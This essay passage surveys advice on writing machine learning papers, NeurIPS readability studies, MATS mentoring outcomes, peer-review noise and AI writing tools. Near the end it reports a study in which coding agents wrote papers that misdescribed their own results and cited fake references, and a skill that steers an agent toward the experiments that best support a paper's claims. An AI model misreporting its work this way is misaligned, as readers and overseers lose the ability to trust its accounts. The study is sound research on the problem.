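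Carlini adapts his introductions to how readily readers will accept the idea. When he submitted a paper on stealing a neural network's weights to a cryptography conference, he spent three pages persuading cryptographers that this was a problem in their field. In another paper, on testing whether models resist inputs designed to fool them, his real message was that almost everyone does this badly. He didn't say so because he expected each reader to think "well, not me". Instead, he gave enough evidence for readers to reach the conclusion themselves. That may work on people who finish the paper, but those who stop at the introduction will miss the message.

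Before making a figure, Nanda asks what the reader should learn from it, then chooses a plot that emphasises that information. For example, an important line can be dark and the others pale. He advises against using red and green to convey key information, since about 4% of people can't easily tell them apart. The caption should explain how to interpret the figure, and ideally the figure and caption would make sense without the main text, though he calls this ambitious. Carlini insists on it, and would split up any figure that a caption can't explain. Farquhar wants the text to identify the particular lines and points that support a claim, and wants writers to check the text against them, because as a reviewer he very often finds descriptions that contradict the graphs.

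Most of the words in a paper should describe exactly what the researchers did and observed. Some interpretability methods produce useless results when misapplied, and readers can only detect this from details that may have seemed trivial to the researchers. By default, Nanda puts background first, then methods, then results. If each claim depends on a different kind of experiment, he puts each method next to its results, because readers would otherwise forget the method before reaching the results.

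The guides disagree most about related work. Nanda covers the most relevant papers in the introduction and puts the related work section, which he thinks often adds little, near the end. He complains about having to cite minor papers to look diligent or polite. Black thinks a good related work section can help a paper "stand the test of time". He wants it to teach the history of the field by grouping earlier methods by theme and explaining what each group got right and missed. Farquhar also organises the section by method and dislikes paper-by-paper lists. Black and Farquhar's approach takes more work, but it helps newcomers, who may still read the paper to learn about the field after better methods have replaced the paper's own.

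Nanda says conclusions are often "kind of useless" and that authors can skip them. Farquhar mostly agrees, but notes that some readers turn straight to the conclusion. Black keeps it as a concise review with a little more analysis than the abstract. Carlini complains that most conclusions repeat the introduction in the past tense, and wants authors to use the space to answer "so what?" Nanda also wants authors to discuss implications, but in the introduction and an optional discussion section. Carlini's placement has the advantage that readers have already seen the evidence. The Bau Lab course also recommends ending on what the work means, and warns against ending with a list of future work, because authors get no credit for things they didn't do.

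### Recurring mistakes in drafts

Nanda blames much unclear writing on the illusion of transparency, an author's false sense that what is clear to them is clear to the reader. After months on a project, authors find its terms and purpose obvious. In September 2025 he advised newcomers to interpretability to assume they would make this mistake. He recommends defining terms and getting feedback from people who can follow the work but haven't been involved in it. Farquhar adds that readers often can't explain why they misunderstood something, or don't realise that they did, so the author has to work out the cause. Carlini writes for the person he was six months earlier.

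Authors already know why their question matters, so they also leave out the motivation and go straight to what they did. Nanda wants the abstract, or at the latest the introduction, to give readers a reason to care before the unconvinced ones give up.

Many researchers leave the writing until the end because they find experiments more fun. Black suggests that students also underestimate how long a paper takes to write because a good one is quick to read. He reminds them that conferences accept papers, not results. Nanda's remedy is the month set aside for writing.

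Researchers overclaim because they want their work to sound as exciting as possible. Nanda argues this is poor strategy, because the competent researchers whose opinions matter most will see through it. An author can instead weaken the claim or strengthen the evidence. Carlini has more than once spent several hours on extra work so he could change "sometimes" to "usually".

Authors may also hide limitations for fear of giving reviewers a reason to reject the paper. Black concedes that reviewers sometimes seize on an admitted weakness "with a vengeance", but he sees no alternative to admitting it. Nanda isn't sure whether candour makes papers easier or harder to publish. He argues that authors know far more about their work than readers do, so readers may miss problems the authors don't mention. As a reader, he starts out believing bold claims are false, and he generally moves on if he spots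 a possible flaw the authors haven't checked.

Authors make their writing needlessly complex because papers are prestigious and they want to sound impressive. Nanda recommends plain language, with jargon only where precision requires it. When he can't understand a paper, he usually ignores it or assumes it is wrong.

### Evidence from machine learning abstracts

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) provides some evidence on this last complaint. It analysed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 papers published between 1987 and 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It compared them with about 2.8 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and 24.5 million from the medical database PubMed.

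Their main measure is Flesch Reading Ease, which starts from about 207 and subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text. The NeurIPS average fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, although one of the paper's captions gives 25 and 10. All 15 readability measures they tried showed a decline in readability. Abstracts in other arXiv fields also became harder to read, but more slowly.

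These scores can't distinguish needless complexity from necessary terminology. Replacing three one-syllable words with "interpretability" in a 150-word abstract lowers the Flesch score by about ten points, nearly as much as the whole decline since 1987, and a specialist would hardly notice. Some other features of style improved, with a trend towards more active narration. The study therefore supports the view that abstracts have become denser, but not Nanda's explanation that authors are trying to impress.

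The results on promotional language are closer to his point. Between 2015 and 2024, the rate of words from a list of sensational terms rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words in NeurIPS abstracts, and the rate of words stressing novelty more than doubled. A paper that calls itself new may be new, and the researchers did not check whether the claims were justified.

Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words between 1987 and 2024. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appear fewer than ten times in the whole collection, compared with 79% across science, so readers learn many acronyms they will seldom see again. Rangarajan and Krishnan propose a limit of two new acronyms per abstract. Black instead encourages his students to invent catchy acronyms and gives them a method for doing so, because a memorable name helps people refer to the work and cite it.

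The researchers also asked six language models to rate the readability of the NeurIPS abstracts. The ratings were roughly stable until 2022 and rose afterwards, which contradicts the formulas' results. Rangarajan and Krishnan think the models rate superficially fluent text highly without accounting for how hard long words and sentences are to read. They may be right, but they didn't test the abstracts on human readers, so the disagreement is unresolved.

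The formulas and the models mostly agree that highly cited papers are easier to read. Within each year, the researchers compared the most cited 10% of NeurIPS papers with the least cited 10%. The most cited had an average Flesch score of 20.8, against 18.7, and their sentences were 1.2 words shorter. They also scored higher for readability on 12 of the 15 measures and with all six models. But the gap is small, and clear writing may not be why these papers were cited more. Well-known research groups, for example, might get more help with their writing and also attract more citations because of their reputation.

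## How the advice is taught and used

Nanda wrote the guide for anyone to use. He also teaches the same skills in person to the scholars he supervises through MATS, who have to write for him before they meet him.

### From work test to paper

For the application round that closed in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem in mechanistic interpretability, and then send him a write-up of what they had learned. The write-up had to include an executive summary, on which they could spend up to two more hours. His ideal application would teach him something new, present evidence for and against a chosen hypothesis, and explain it all clearly. He told applicants not to rush the write-up and listed clear writing among the qualities he values, along with technical skill, scepticism and good taste in problems.

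About 32 people would then join a paid five-week online trial. They would study and do short projects part time for three weeks, then spend two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda would choose about eight of them, largely on their sprint results, for a 12-week programme in Berkeley. Each pair would write a paper there and meet him for an hour and a half a week. Scholars often stay on for another three to twelve months to finish.

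The process has changed little. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 30 people entered Nanda's training phase that winter and 10 went on to the research phase. The call for summer 2026, which Ha (2025) circulated as *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, again offered about 32 trial places and eight research places. Of the people who missed the final cut in one 2025 cohort, five found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda, offers to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take.

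Nanda describes his main job as lending scholars his research taste while they develop their own. He thinks taste takes a long time to acquire because feedback is poor, but very little time to use. A scholar might spend weeks on an experiment that a mentor could have ruled out in a minute. With four pairs of scholars, the meetings take six hours of Nanda's week, and each pair gets 18 hours over the 12 weeks.

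A short list of claims and evidence suits such meetings. Suppose a pair claims that their probe detects when a model is lying, and supports this with one dataset. Nanda might ask whether the lies in the dataset are longer than the true answers, and suggest a test in which the lengths match. The pair can then run that test before they write the paper, and next time they may think of the question themselves. Elsewhere in the series, Nanda compares mentorship to "supervised data", the labelled examples from which a model learns. His scholars have told him that he is good at finding flaws but can be fairly blunt.

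### Outcomes and their causes

By mid-2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. In a single call for applicants, he variously credited "all" recent scholars, "almost all" of them and "the typical scholar" with publishing at a top conference as joint first author. Many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

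ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists 46 by Nanda, several of them from ICLR 2026. That count covers all his indexed work, not just his papers with MATS scholars.

These figures can't show how much the writing advice helped. Most of the work counted in mid-2025 predates the guide, so it could only reflect advice Nanda gave in person. His scholars also got help choosing problems and designing experiments, and over the same years language models became much more useful for coding and searching the literature.

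Nanda also selects people who have already shown, in the application and the sprint, that they can do research and write it up. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data (2026) gives some idea of how much selection matters across the programme. Its section *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, the predictions ranked the one who had published higher about three times in four. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. Still, some of the difference in output was predictable before the programme began.

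Another part, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through MATS's central application process for summer 2026. Fourteen scored too low to pass its second stage, but mentors still ranked eight of them as people they might take, almost the same proportion as the five they ranked of the nine who passed. Nanda's work test may reveal ability that the central score misses, or his training may have improved the trainees. Some of the rankings may also have come from Nanda himself. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

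MATS's own evaluations measure the programme as a whole. In the winter of 2023–24, scholars estimated that their research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of 10. Rocket and colleagues' definition of taste includes choosing questions and knowing when to stop, as well as knowing how to present findings. Mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. The scholars received marks for a research plan and a talk, but not for a paper.

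In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Asked how MATS had affected their publications, 78% said the work possibly or probably would not have happened without it, but only 8% said MATS had made its quality "much higher". Of all the results in these evaluations, that last figure comes closest to measuring writing, but it also covers research quality.

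In a later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. In autumn 2026, MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme had produced more than 215 publications in four years.

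### Science first, packaging last

Nanda advises the people he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then work out near the end how to make the paper as attractive as possible to a conference. If the changes make the work noticeably worse, they can undo them before posting the public version. He thinks that, at least in AI safety, doing work that people respect matters more than getting into conferences.

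In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda calls peer review "notoriously terrible for seeking truth". He believes reviewers favour work that feels novel and shiny, and dislike work that seems weird or challenges their beliefs. As evidence, he cites a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, but it measured how often two committees agreed on the same papers, not what kinds of work reviewers prefer.

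In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the conference organisers Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Both committees judged 882 of these papers and disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them (23.0%). On average, a committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%.

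The two committees accepted 99 of the same papers, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Even so, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The organisers later asked the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement.

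The experiment therefore shows that peer review is noisy, though better than a lottery. Nanda may be right about reviewers' tastes, but he needs different evidence, because the experiment doesn't show what reviewers like. If every reviewer undervalued replications, both committees would reject them, which would count as agreement. A shared preference for novelty could even make decisions more consistent. To detect such a preference, the organisers could have presented the same study to one committee as a new discovery and to the other as a replication.

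The noise in peer review has mixed implications for Nanda's advice. A paper with an independent 50% chance at each conference has an 87.5% chance of acceptance within three attempts, so researchers can resubmit it without compromising the science. But borderline papers are also the ones for which small changes in presentation might change the decision.

Resubmitting takes months, which a student applying for jobs may not have. Nanda concedes that he is in a fortunate position, and that first-author papers at top conferences can meaningfully help newcomers' careers, especially the first one or two. At the end of the 2023–24 winter programme, over 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Nanda prominently mentions top-conference papers when he recruits scholars, but adds that publishing is a bonus and good research is the priority.

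Packaging also can't do much about the choice of project. In the last month, authors can change the title, explain more clearly what is new, or add citations that reviewers expect, but they can't turn a replication into a new method. Nanda's order of work should disadvantage newcomers least if they start with a project that reviewers will probably like anyway. His suggestion that beginners try to beat the best existing method on a stated measure fits that description well, but the replications and negative results he values don't.

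The standard format also favors claims that authors can fully defend, so it leaves out the practical knowledge that Nanda would put in an appendix or a blog post, such as an idea that confused the researchers for months before it made sense, or how people tend to overreact to the results. He thinks such knowledge is often among the most valuable products of a project.

Nanda says few people read appendices, so a blog post is probably the better choice. It may do little for an academic career, but it is a normal way to publish in AI safety. In the 2024 alumni survey, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The researchers who tested sparse autoencoder probes described their false starts in such a post.

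### Instructions for AI tools

In 2025, a reader of the first post in Nanda's series commented that they condensed such posts into system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before any request. They planned to do the same for their organisation's automated safety researcher. With their revised prompt, a coding agent had run a variation on a published experiment with almost no help, but they had not systematically tested how much the research advice contributed.

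In January 2026, the researcher Maksym Andriushchenko, under the username max-andr, posted *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It combines Nanda's advice with that of Ethan Perez, Jakob Foerster and Jacob Steinhardt. The file keeps most of Nanda's checks on evidence but omits his views on peer review and practical knowledge. It also doesn't attribute individual pieces of advice, so the model receives different people's opinions as instructions, even where they conflict. For example, one instruction is to match the strength of a claim to the evidence, with hedged claims as an option, while another is that hedge words "should almost always be dropped".

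Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing* is a skill, a set of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, and it comes with the company's Hermes agent by default. It credits Nanda with the idea of the narrative, but requires the agent to fit the contribution into a single sentence. It also includes his equal-time rule without mentioning that he was half joking. It isn't clear what equal time would mean for an agent that can write an abstract in seconds.

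Nous Research instructs the agent to "deliver complete drafts, not questions" unless there are major unknowns. When a project has branched into several lines of experiments, the agent is told to find the path that best supports the paper's claims and put the dead ends in an appendix. This is close to what Katz feared when he objected to storytelling in science, but the skill has safeguards, including a log of failed experiments and a requirement to confirm in at least two sources that each cited paper exists.

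In the guide, Nanda suggests that authors use language models to search the literature and summarise their research notes, then check the summary for anything missing or misleading. An author with writer's block can ask a model for a first draft but should not just copy it into the paper. He finds that these drafts sometimes contain good ideas, and that frustration with a bad one can get an author writing.

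Nanda accepts some AI-written prose. He thanked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as his "co-author" on the first post in the series, after giving it his old posts and a long voice memo. In 2025, applicants to his stream could use models for anything, including writing, although he warned that he would reject documents that "read like LLM slop". By contrast, MATS barred applicants for summer 2026 from using models to write any part of the general application, unless a test or form allowed it.

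Authors who start by correcting a complete, fluent draft from an agent may also miss gaps in their own thinking. Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up, because writing reveals such gaps.

### Polish and soundness

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that polish was a poor guide to soundness in AI-written papers. Three agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, chose research ideas, ran experiments and wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. The agents' writing instructions drew on other researchers' advice, so the study did not test Nanda's.

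An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference averaged 5.42. But the automated scores barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones, with averages that differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

The researchers then had the agents review the papers with access to the code and experiment logs, and average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Manual checks found that 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's described results or methods that didn't match the files. Fake or incorrect references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

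Newer models have since replaced all three, so these error rates are out of date. Reviewing only the manuscript is still a problem whichever model is used, because an invented number looks the same on the page as a measured one. Readers therefore have another reason to want the code and data that Nanda asks authors to share.

In *PaperMentor*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that comments on drafts but does not rewrite them. They gave a language model a library of instructions based on published writing guides (not including Nanda's), faculty feedback, good papers and conference reviews. Fourteen researchers, from undergraduates to PhD students, rated comments from the tutor and from the same model without the library, not knowing which was which.

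They judged 67.5% of the tutor's comments valid (correct and relevant), compared with 61.0% for the model alone. They found 90.6% actionable (clear about what to change), compared with 86.5%. The library helped a little but made the comments less concise. The study did not measure whether the papers improved.

These percentages also imply that at least 23% of the tutor's comments were actionable but not valid, meaning they told the author clearly what to change but were wrong or irrelevant. Beginners without a mentor, who most need such a tool, would find it harder than experienced researchers to recognise these comments and ignore them.
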